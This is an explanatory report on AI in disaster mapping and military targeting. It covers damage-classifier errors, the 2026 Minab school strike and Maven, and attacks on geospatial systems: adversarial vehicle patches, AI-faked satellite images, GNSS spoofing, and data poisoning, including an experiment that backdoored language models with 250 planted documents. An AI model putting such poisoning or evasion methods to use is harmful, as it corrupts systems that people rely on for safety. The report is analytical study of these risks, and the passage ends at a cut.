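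Two methods of mapping damage from Venezuela's earthquakes gave very different results for Caracas. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOTOSM), a volunteer mapping organisation, used a classifier trained on xBD, a public collection of labelled images from past disasters. HOTOSM's *2026 Venezuela earthquake* reports that the classifier marked 821 buildings as destroyed and about 21,000 as damaged across six areas with about 220,000 buildings. In Caracas, the classifier marked nearly 14,000 buildings as damaged or destroyed, while a separate method using satellite radar detected no damage there.

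HOTOSM warns that much of the damage in Caracas was inside buildings or on weak ground floors, where an overhead camera can't see it. A building can lose its ground floor and still have an intact roof. The Caracas map is therefore meant only to help people decide where to look more closely, and it could flag undamaged buildings or miss damaged ones.

Free Press Journal's *Satellite assessment indicates widespread damage* reports that the radar researchers estimated about 58,870 buildings were damaged or destroyed across the whole region. An official count a few days later was 855, according to the disaster information service RSOE EDIS. The two figures cover different things. Radar detects sudden changes in a surface, which may have causes other than structural damage, and officials had little time to inspect buildings. The researchers described their figure as preliminary and unverified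 on the ground.

The clearest comparison with ground surveys is for rubble. On 29 June, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) used satellite images, AI and engineering assumptions to estimate that the earthquakes had left 1.2 million tonnes of it. By mid-July, sharper images and field checks had raised the estimate to 2.1 million tonnes, according to UNDP's *The power of data*. Officials using the first figure would have planned for little more than half the truckloads needed. UNDP had warned from the start that the estimate needed field inspections, and the government now bases its debris planning on the revised figure.

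A damage map can detect real damage but place it at the wrong building. After a magnitude 7.4 earthquake in Colombia on 10 August 2026, the EU's Copernicus service marked 543 points of possible or confirmed building damage. Mestre Carrillo and colleagues could match 430 of these points to separate buildings within 10 metres. Rescue crews using the other 113 might have gone to the wrong address. The researchers labelled the remaining buildings "no visible damage" rather than undamaged.

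### What errors cost on a map of 10,000 buildings

Suppose an earthquake destroys 500 of a city's 10,000 buildings. A classifier misses 20% of the destroyed buildings and wrongly marks 5% of the intact ones as destroyed. It finds 400 destroyed buildings and misses 100, but it also marks 475 of the 9,500 intact buildings as destroyed. More than half of the buildings it marks as destroyed are therefore intact.

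This map is correct for 94% of buildings, but a map that showed no destruction anywhere would be correct for 95%, because 9,500 of the 10,000 buildings are intact. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a damage map is useful.

The agency could set the classifier to mark a building only when the signs of damage are strong. Under the table's assumptions, this lowers false alarms to 1% of intact buildings and raises misses to 40% of destroyed ones.

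| Setting | Destroyed buildings found | Destroyed buildings missed | False alarms | Marked buildings that are destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 400 | 100 | 475 | 46% |
| Strict | 300 | 200 | 95 | 76% |

If rescue crews can visit 200 buildings a day, they will finish the strict list in about two days and reach 300 destroyed buildings. If they worked through the lenient list in random order, they would reach only about 180 in the same time. But if they stopped at the end of the strict list, they would miss 100 destroyed buildings that appear only on the lenient list. The best plan is to start with the strict list and then visit the rest of the lenient one.

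The same classifier does much worse where destruction is rare. If only 20 of the 10,000 buildings had collapsed, the lenient setting would find 16 of them and produce 499 false alarms, so only 3% of the marked buildings would be destroyed. Crews in a lightly damaged city could spend most of their time checking buildings that hadn't collapsed, even though the classifier helps crews near the epicentre.

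### How one map can misdirect several agencies

Relief organisations often work from the same maps, since few can produce their own within hours. After the earthquakes in Venezuela, UN-SPIDER, the UN's programme for using space data in disasters, shared imagery and maps with many humanitarian partners, according to its *Supporting the International Response*. Sharing saves time and prevents duplicated work. But if the map misses a badly damaged neighbourhood, the rescue teams, the shelter agency and the people planning rubble clearance may all focus elsewhere. Each may then assume from the others' absence that the neighbourhood needs no help.

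Human checks may not catch this. In Venezuela, volunteers looked at satellite images of places the AI had flagged and voted on whether they saw damage. An area counted as confirmed if more than half said yes, according to HOTOSM's *Validated damage areas*. The vote makes the confirmed damage more reliable, but it can't reveal damaged buildings that the AI never flagged. The volunteers also viewed the city from above, so they could easily overlook the same crushed ground floors.

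To find such errors, someone has to visit buildings that the map shows as intact. In the worked example, 100 of the 9,125 buildings that the lenient map leaves unmarked are destroyed. A random check of 100 unmarked buildings would find at least one of these about two-thirds of the time, and a check of 300 would do so about 96% of the time. If the missed buildings are all in one neighbourhood, a few visits to each neighbourhood would work better than a random check.

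### When the power and the network fail

Even a correct warning may not reach people if their power or internet connection fails. Google's earthquake alerts need Wi-Fi or mobile data, and Google Flood Hub needs an internet connection. In a power cut, a home router usually stops at once. A phone and the nearest mobile mast can run on batteries, but not for long unless someone can recharge them.

In *GeoAI guardians*, the disaster researcher Srivastava simulates the failure of one electricity substation in the Indian state of Odisha. The failure spreads to six distribution zones within two hours, telecom batteries run out by the eighth hour, and four district hospitals lose their intensive care units within 24 hours. These times come from a model that Srivastava is promoting, not from a measured outage, but they show the order in which services could fail.

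Flood warnings are particularly exposed to this problem because a cyclone can knock out the power when it reaches land, while a river further inland may not peak until a day or more later. By then the masts in Srivastava's scenario would have been down for many hours. The flood model could still be running normally in a distant data centre, because it relies mainly on weather forecasts rather than local gauge readings. Its operators might see a good forecast and not realise that the village in danger never received it.

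Network damage is less likely to block the alert for the first shock of an earthquake, because Google sends it before the strong shaking has damaged most of the network. Alerts for later shocks are more likely to be lost. The 2023 earthquakes caused major disruption to communications in Türkiye, according to *Post Earthquake Damage Mapping via Remote Sensing*, so some people may have had no connection when the second one struck. Power cuts can also weaken detection when aftershocks are likely, because the app-based phone network monitors for earthquakes only while a phone is charging and so loses sensors wherever the electricity is off.

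Wildfire cameras have a similar weakness. A fire can burn through the power line or data link that serves a camera, leaving the smoke-detection software without images. Dispatchers could mistake the lack of an alert for a lack of smoke, unless the system shows them that the camera is offline. The fire may also disable the nearest phone mast, which would cut off emergency calls from the public.

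## What did the Minab school strike show about AI-assisted targeting?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood next to a naval base, and US target data still listed its building as part of the base. That mistake was years old, and nobody has shown that AI created it. But officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation partly blame staff who relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, some of whom expected the system to flag outdated information. By late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

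### The strike and the death toll

The missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., when 170 to 264 pupils were there, according to Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails*. After the first missile hit, the principal reportedly moved children into a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room.

The base next door belonged to the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and was a lawful target. The attack hit at least six buildings there, according to a Reuters investigation that The Business Standard published as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. NPR's review of satellite images, described in Michigan Public's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026), also pointed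 to a precision strike on the whole complex. So the missiles probably hit where they were aimed, and the error was in the choice of target.

Counts of the dead differ. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children. Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren, though the groups he listed add up to 155. Early figures were higher. NPR reported about 165 deaths, and Iranian officials reported 175. The UN mission itself reported more than 168 in March, so its September count of 157 is probably the most reliable.

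President Trump at first blamed Iran, but the weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to have used in this war. On 19 May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, acknowledged that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility.

### How the school stayed on the target list

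The school building was once part of the naval base, but a fence went up between the two between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times (2026) also found in satellite images that the watchtowers were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. Bloomberg later found that the walls and separate entrances were apparently complete by 2017 and that playground markings were visible in a 2018 image, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

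Anyone with access to commercial satellite images can check this part of the story, but accounts of what happened inside the US military are much harder to verify because nearly all of them come from anonymous officials.

People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still labelled the building as military when it passed its data to Central Command. Officers there reportedly produced coordinates for the strike without checking the label against recent images.

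One analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. The note therefore never reached the people preparing the strike. Other staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry.

The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it, so one group of analysts can know for years that a site has changed while another group plans an attack on it.

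The DIA is developing an automated replacement called MARS, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, but it is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. When reporters asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson referred only to the thorough work of the agency's analysts. Finishing MARS on time might not have saved the school, because a new database would have needed a link to the tool that held the 2019 note.

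Outdated target data caused trouble long before Maven existed. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it relied on an old map. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some US target data were 10 or 20 years old.

The old label explains the Minab strike more convincingly than old satellite images do. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the walls, entrances and playground were already there. Newer images would have shown much the same thing, so catching the error would still have required someone to look closely and question the label.

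The military's own software may have prompted people to do that. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency". The sources believed this led directly to the strike. Their account is more damaging than the story of the lost note, because it means people who could have delayed the attack had a reason to. How damaging depends on what the warnings contained, since a general notice that an entry is old is much easier to dismiss than a message that the building may now be a school.

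Speed and staffing probably mattered too. Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the first day, with more than 1,000 targets, left less time for extra checks. The Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90% in recent years, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and nobody from any of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the attack.

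The naval base was a fixed site, however, so planners could have checked it long before the war. If it takes an hour to compare a site's old and new images and look it up on public maps, 25 people could check 1,000 sites in one 40-hour week, while Central Command's one remaining specialist would need almost half a year. By this rough estimate, the military could have checked the whole list properly, but not with the staff it had kept for the purpose.

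### Was AI to blame?

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans for the strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They said the military mainly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while the Minab base had probably been on a list that analysts had compiled over decades. By their account, human analysts had either missed the changes in the satellite images and the public information about the school, or failed to add this information to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than a human-led system.

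Bloomberg's investigation, published on 18 September, attributed a larger role to AI. Torpey reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review described three failures, which were bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and overreliance on Maven. The Minab site was one of the candidates entered into Maven, which returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Work on the target list, which had once taken hours, took minutes. Some users expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why.

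A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. These features have reportedly caught some anomalies already. They suggest that Palantir could have built such a check earlier if the military had asked for one, but they don't prove that Maven malfunctioned at Minab, since software can work as designed and still lack a check that its users think it has.

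The accounts from March and September are compatible. People gave the building a false label, software helped turn the label into a recommendation, and people approved the attack. Ranking a target by importance doesn't test whether its label is true, so a school labeled as a naval base ranks as high on the first day of a war as a real base does. Just Security warned that a system like Maven could make an old error look like the result of fresh analysis, which would have made officers less likely to question it.

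CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts are harder to combine, and they suggest different remedies. If commanders saw warnings and ignored them, more warnings may help little unless somebody has the authority to hold back a target until it has been checked. If officers assumed that Maven would warn them and it had no such feature, adding one should help. Both accounts could be true if they describe different people or different software.

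The role of Claude, the language model inside Maven, is also unclear. According to The Decoder, it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. Neither links Claude to the choice of the school.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is likely, since US doctrine leaves the decision to commanders, but a commander could still have made it without checking the target carefully. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether it used the optional procedure for verifying the intelligence behind them.

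The Pentagon could settle many of these questions. In March it opened an independent investigation under a general from outside Central Command, and Central Command received the findings in April, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN's reporting. An official said the delay was due to the need to examine mistakes going back years. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) says the report was still unreleased on 26 November.

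The secrecy may also have kept the military from learning from the strike. CNN's sources said Central Command let only a few officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have used it. By early July, military leaders had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. One source said this review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a similar review contradicted the president's claims about an attack on Iran's nuclear sites.

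In September, the UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Reasonable grounds are a lower standard than the proof a criminal court would need. The mission concluded that US forces had acted recklessly and had not done "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target. Just Security had earlier argued that the failure to verify was unlawful but probably not a war crime, because nobody involved appeared to know that the building was a school. It said evidence that commanders had been specifically warned could change that. It also argued that no military can delegate its legal duty to verify a target to an algorithm.

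### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike cannot show whether AI makes targeting more or less accurate overall. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm in war, looked for broader evidence in Somalia. According to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), the US military introduced Maven's image-recognition software at an air base there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts for the two years on either side, from which rates per 100 strikes can be calculated.

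| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times as many |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times as many |
| Civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 | 32% higher |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | Higher |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the greater number of strikes. If the death rate had stayed at 39 per 100 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore came from the extra strikes, and 19 from the higher rate.

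That higher rate could be partly due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. Even if the risk had not changed, a gap at least this large between the two periods would appear roughly a quarter of the time. Deaths per strike vary even more, because a single attack on a crowded place can kill many people.

Even a clear increase would not show that Maven caused it, because the rules for strikes had also changed. In March 2017, President Trump declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", according to The Intercept (2020). Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure civilians. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Each of these changes could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths without any AI.

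The new rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so Airwars' earlier period includes strikes under both the old and new rules. A fairer test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, in similar places and against similar targets. Nobody outside the military can make this comparison, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

The counts are also uncertain. Airwars records the minimum number of civilians killed in strikes that people attribute to the United States, and some of those attributions may be wrong. Experts told The Intercept that the looser rules may have led the military to count more dead civilians as combatants.

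Shabibi cautiously concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia. This is fair, and it counts against officials and companies who claim that it did. But the same figures cannot show that Maven increased the harm. Asked about the analysis, Palantir said that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but gave no figures for Somalia.

Early versions of Maven were often inaccurate. According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers first trained Maven on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. Air Force Times reports that in Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven's overall accuracy was about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Image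 recognition has improved since then, so these figures don't reliably indicate how accurate the present system is.

But better recognition would not always protect civilians. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat said he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was treating the people inside as a threat.

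### Could AI prevent such errors?

The strongest evidence that AI could help is that the information that would have saved the Minab school was public. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could check each target against services such as Google Maps and flag any mismatch for a human reviewer. It could also compare old and recent satellite images and point out a new wall, a separate entrance or a playground. People can make these checks too, but they get tired, and nobody made them for Minab in time.

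The main benefit would be to direct scarce reviewers to the sites that most need checking. Suppose that 10 sites on a list of 1,000 have become schools, clinics or homes. Software flags 8 of them, along with 10% of the other 990. A reviewer has 107 sites to examine instead of 1,000. At an hour per site, one person could finish in less than three weeks instead of almost half a year. The software would still miss two of the civilian sites, so no one should conclude from a low number of flags that the rest of the list is safe.

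The check would work best where public maps are good. A village school in Somalia may have no website and no entry on Google Maps, so finding nothing there would prove little. Iran or any other opponent could also mark a real base as a school to protect it. The result should therefore prompt a closer look, but should not by itself determine whether to strike. The public source also has to be independent of the military's records. If software compares a target only with MIDB and reports based on it, an error in MIDB will go unnoticed because the reports will repeat it.

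Central Command has moved in this direction since the strike, tightening its targeting procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. But there are no public figures on how many errors the new checks catch or miss. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features in AI tools that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that only copies existing work can speed up that kind of error.

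Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, sees the shortage of skilled people as part of the problem. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, but also that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, he said, he could barely find people for it. An automatic check is much less useful without trained people to investigate what it finds.

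Even if AI makes each strike safer, it can raise total civilian deaths by making many more strikes possible. In Somalia, civilian deaths per 100 strikes would have had to fall from 39 to 16 for the toll to stay at 25. If a system let an air force hit ten times as many targets in a day, civilian deaths per target would have to fall by 90% to keep the day's toll from rising.

The comparison is less severe over a whole war if AI only helps an air force get through a fixed list of targets sooner. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list in Iran was mostly exhausted. But a faster campaign leaves less time to find and correct a mistake before the next strike. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US diplomat, told O'Connor that because AI now does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommended targets, a flaw in its design can easily cause outsized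 problems. A missing check in Maven affects every target that passes through it, not just the few buildings a careless analyst might mislabel.

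## How can satellite images and positioning signals be faked or blocked?

Interference with satellite navigation is the most common of these attacks. In 2025 airlines lost GPS about 57 times per 1,000 flights. AI-generated satellite images spread widely during the 2026 war with Iran and misled the public, but there is no known case of one entering an official system. Printed patterns that hide a vehicle from an image detector have worked in some field tests and failed in others. Planting errors in training data has worked in laboratory experiments, but there is no known case of this being done to a geospatial system in use.

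### Decoys, camouflage and printed patterns

A decoy gives a detector something false to find, and camouflage hides something real. Both are much older than AI. Before the 1944 landings in Normandy, the Allies set out inflatable tanks in England to mislead German intelligence. A good decoy tank can fool both people and software because it looks real from above. Nobody outside the military can say how often decoys fool AI detectors in current wars, since armies rarely publish their mistakes. One popular example from 2026 was fake. In *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base*, Islam found that someone had used Google's AI tools to make a picture, shared in March, that seemed to show US forces had bombed aircraft painted on the ground.

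An adversarial pattern printed on a sheet and placed on a car's roof lowers the detection software's confidence that a car is there, though a person would still see one. Detectors report only objects that score above a set confidence threshold, so if the threshold is 50% and the pattern lowers the car's score from 90% to 25%, the software doesn't report the car.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, first tried this by pasting patterns into aerial photographs. They then printed the patterns, put them on or around three real cars, and filmed the cars from a building about 40 metres high and a drone at about 60 metres. The accuracy score in the table combines missed cars and false alarms.

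| Pattern | Accuracy in edited photographs | Confidence left in edited photographs | Confidence left outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Random, on the roof | 20% | 71% | Not reported |
| Optimised, on the roof | 6% | 27% | 20–34% from 40 m; 21–75% from 60 m |
| Optimised, around the car | 7% | 14% | 43–75% from 40 m |

The roof pattern worked about as well from 40 metres as it had on the computer, but less reliably from 60. The pattern around the car was the strongest on the computer but lost much of its effect outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest this is because it depends on an exact position relative to the car, and small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disturb that position.

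A random pattern alone cut accuracy from 56% to 20%, which means that covering the roof caused much of the loss. The outdoor test compared patterned cars only with bare ones, so it can't separate the effect of the pattern's design from the effect of covering the roof. It also measured average confidence, which doesn't show how many cars the detector missed. The attackers had a full copy of the detector, an older model called YOLOv3.

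*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) reports a less successful test, which compared each optimised decal with an ordinary one of the same size. In simulated drone images, the optimised decals hid at most 2.6 percentage points more vehicles from any of four detectors. They worked better against some segmentation models, which label every pixel as vehicle or background.

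Shrestha and colleagues then put printed decals on two model cars and photographed them at distances equivalent to a drone's height. None of the 21 attempts within the simulated range of heights succeeded, and the only success came from closer than that range. But the simulation had predicted a success rate of only about 12%, and at that rate 21 independent attempts would all fail about 7% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that printing ruined the attack.

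Earlier outdoor tests also produced conflicting results. Shrestha and colleagues cite one team that reported success with patterns on and near real cars, and another that found the attack much harder than previous work had suggested.

### Why digital results weaken outdoors

A camera blurs fine detail, and the blur increases with distance. Shrestha and colleagues measure this as

ρ = R × g / s

where R is the number of coloured elements across the decal, s its width, g the width of ground that one image pixel covers, and ρ the number of elements that fall across one pixel. With 256 elements across 2 metres and pixels of 5.6 cm, ρ is about 7, so the camera blends roughly seven elements in each direction into one colour.

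In the simulation, the attack's success rate against one segmentation model fell from 69% at heights of 19–30 metres to 4% at 50–63 metres. It also fell from 29% when the camera pointed almost straight down to zero when it was tilted more than 60 degrees from vertical.

This method should therefore work less well against satellites. A 2-metre decal spans about 36 pixels in the drone's image but fewer than 7 in a sharp commercial satellite image, where each pixel covers about 30 cm. A pattern that hides a truck from a low-flying drone probably won't hide it from a satellite, although a net over the truck might hide it from both.

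Printers also can't reproduce every colour on a screen, and sunlight changes the colours they do print. A real decal has to work in every image the camera takes, while an attacker who can edit the image file can use a new pattern each time. When Shrestha and colleagues made a new printable pattern for each of 24 simulated images, every attack on the segmentation model succeeded. A single printable pattern for all 24 succeeded in 42% of them.

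### Fake satellite images in the conflicts of 2025 and 2026

AI-made or AI-edited satellite images circulated after the four-day war between India and Pakistan in 2025, and many more appeared during the war with Iran. In the best-known case, the Tehran Times, a state-aligned Iranian newspaper, posted "before" and "after" images that supposedly showed the destruction of a US radar in Qatar. The "before" image was a real Google Earth image from February 2025, but it showed a US naval base in Bahrain. The "after" image was an AI-edited version of it. The post had more than 950,000 views, according to DW's *Fact check* (2026).

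Fact-checkers exposed it in several ways. Chopra (2026) reports in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* that cars stood in identical positions in both pictures. Buildings also changed shape between them. Google's detection tool found SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their images, according to AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*.

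Iran had hit the Bahrain base, and genuine satellite images showed damage there, but not the damage shown in the fake image. Someone who learned only that the image was fake could easily have concluded that the base was undamaged.

Other fakes had cruder faults. DW found that an account posing as the Chinese company MizarVision had posted an image of a burning refinery in Qatar with nearly identical smoke plumes. The picture of the painted aircraft contained meaningless coordinates. *Fact Check* (Thompson, 2026) showed that a different fake of a destroyed radar in Qatar looked nothing like the real site.

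A newer image of the same place is stronger evidence of whether a picture is real than visual faults are, because image generators are producing fewer such faults. After militants attacked the airport in Niamey, Niger, on 29 January 2026, news reports carried a picture that supposedly showed it on fire. The satellite company Vantor had photographed the airport that day and could see that the picture was fake and showed a different airport, according to SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*.

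An edited image can also show a real event. On the first day of the war with Iran, Vantor released a black-and-white photograph of a burning ship, and an X account using MizarVision's name posted what Vantor says was an AI-coloured copy. SpaceNews attributes the post to the company, but MizarVision says any X account in its name is an impostor, according to DW. Invented colours could cause errors in software that uses colour to identify smoke, oil or vegetation.

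On 30 July 2026 Google added a tool to Google Earth that let anyone make fake satellite images by typing a description, and withdrew it a day later. While the tool was available, NPR used it to make images of a flooded US Capitol and of fires on Iran's Kharg Island, home to a major oil terminal (NPR, *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, 2026). Google pointed out that every image carried its watermark, but few people will check a picture before sharing it, and the watermark doesn't identify fakes from tools that don't add one.

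Small edits to a satellite image are harder to catch than a faked scene of a burning city. Researchers at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory built a test set of 60 satellite images, half of which contain a change such as an added aircraft or building. Geoawesome's *Satellite Deepfakes Need More Than a “Real or Fake” Label* reports that the smallest inserts are 16 by 16 pixels. That is under 0.03% of a million-pixel image, but at 30 cm per pixel it covers a square almost 5 metres wide, enough for a vehicle. The test set records exactly which pixels changed, so developers can check whether a detector finds the edit. The set is too small to train a detector, and Oak Ridge has not yet published a comparison of existing ones.

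### Has a fake reached an official system?

All the fakes above circulated in public, and there is no evidence that any of them changed a target list, a damage map or an official warning. Governments might keep such an error secret, but it is unlikely because they get most of their satellite images from their own satellites or directly from established companies, with a record of the sensor, the time and everyone who handled the file. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has had an engineering team to certify its images, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA working with NRO to target satellite imagery ‘deep fakes’*. In *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists also considers it unlikely that fake images alone would influence targeting, and is more concerned about panic and public opinion.

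An attacker who broke into a satellite company or a government archive could get around these safeguards, because the false image would come from a trusted source. Vantor's head of security raises this possibility in Laudermilch's *Firewalls won’t protect GEOINT companies. Cyber resilience will, if we act now*, but does not describe a real case.

Fake images are easier to introduce through news and social media, which analysts use to decide where to look and some AI systems process automatically. The Niamey picture had appeared in news reports before Vantor exposed it. Relief groups without their own supply of images may be more vulnerable than armed forces, particularly when satellite companies restrict access during a war and fakes circulate in place of real images.

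### Planted errors in training data

An attacker can also corrupt a model before it is used by planting false examples in its training data, which researchers call data poisoning. Wrong labels can make the model less accurate overall. A more targeted attack trains it to respond to a hidden trigger. For example, the planted images might show trucks with a certain roof marking, labeled as empty ground. The model would find ordinary trucks and pass its tests, but miss those with the marking.

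An attacker can corrupt a model by tampering with a tiny share of its training data. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute used 250 planted documents to give language models a hidden trigger. The same number worked on models of very different sizes, and made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. This suggests that an attacker may need a fixed number of false examples rather than a fixed percentage of the data. The models learned from text, though, so the experiment doesn't show how many satellite images an attacker would have to alter.

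The percentage of a whole dataset that an attacker alters can understate the damage for images too. Suppose a collection of a million satellite images includes only 500 of a rare missile launcher. An attacker who changes the labels on 50 of them has altered 0.005% of the collection but 10% of the examples the model will learn from for that launcher.

Training data, including the records behind Google's flash flood model, already contain accidental errors, but planted errors can do more harm because they all bias the model in the same direction. Google drew those records from news reports, so a report that presented a fake picture of a flood as real could in principle become a false training example.

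### Jamming and spoofing

A GNSS receiver works out its position from the time that signals take to arrive from several satellites:

distance = speed of light × travel time

A timing error of a millionth of a second puts the receiver's measured distance from a satellite off by 300 metres, because the signal travels at the speed of light. Jamming drowns out the satellites' signals with radio noise, and the receiver usually reports that it has lost its position. Spoofing imitates the satellites with false signals. If the receiver accepts them, it reports a wrong position without warning, which is a silent failure.

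Positioning signals can be faked or blocked because the real ones are weak when they reach the ground, as the infrastructure charity EIS Council explains. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up. A transmitter 20 km away is a thousand times closer, so at equal power its signal arrives about a million times stronger. Hills and the Earth's curve shield a receiver on the ground, but an aircraft at an altitude of 10 km has a clear line to transmitters more than 350 km away. This helps explain why a war can disrupt flights in neighbouring countries.

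Airlines have the best records of GPS interference. The airline association IATA (2026) counted 28 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 40 in 2023, 56 in 2024 and 57 in 2025, though the 2025 figure may rise as late reports come in. Jamming rose 67% and spoofing 193% from 2023 to 2025, according to IATA's safety report for 2025, as cited in Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026).

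Estimates of the number of incidents differ widely. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ cites more than 430,000 in 2024, or about 36,000 a month. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, recorded 36,253 over 21 months, or about 1,700 a month, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. The two totals probably cover different things, so the trend within one series is more reliable than any total. For spoofing alone, a separate working group estimated 41,000 affected flights in one month, or roughly 1,350 a day.

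Interference with satellite positioning signals has spread well beyond war zones. Signal losses in Latin America and the Caribbean have risen significantly since September 2025, according to IATA-ALTA's *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026). Noëth (2026) reports in *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* that suspected jamming affected dozens of aircraft over and around the Netherlands on 9 November 2026.

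A country's own forces can also cause the interference. In May 2026 a medical plane crashed into mountains in New Mexico at night after a military jamming exercise knocked out its GPS, according to NPR's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026). The official preliminary report mentions jamming, according to FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference*, but such reports don't determine the cause. Pilots have other instruments, and losing GPS doesn't normally bring down a plane.

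### What a wrong position does to a drone, a balloon and an image

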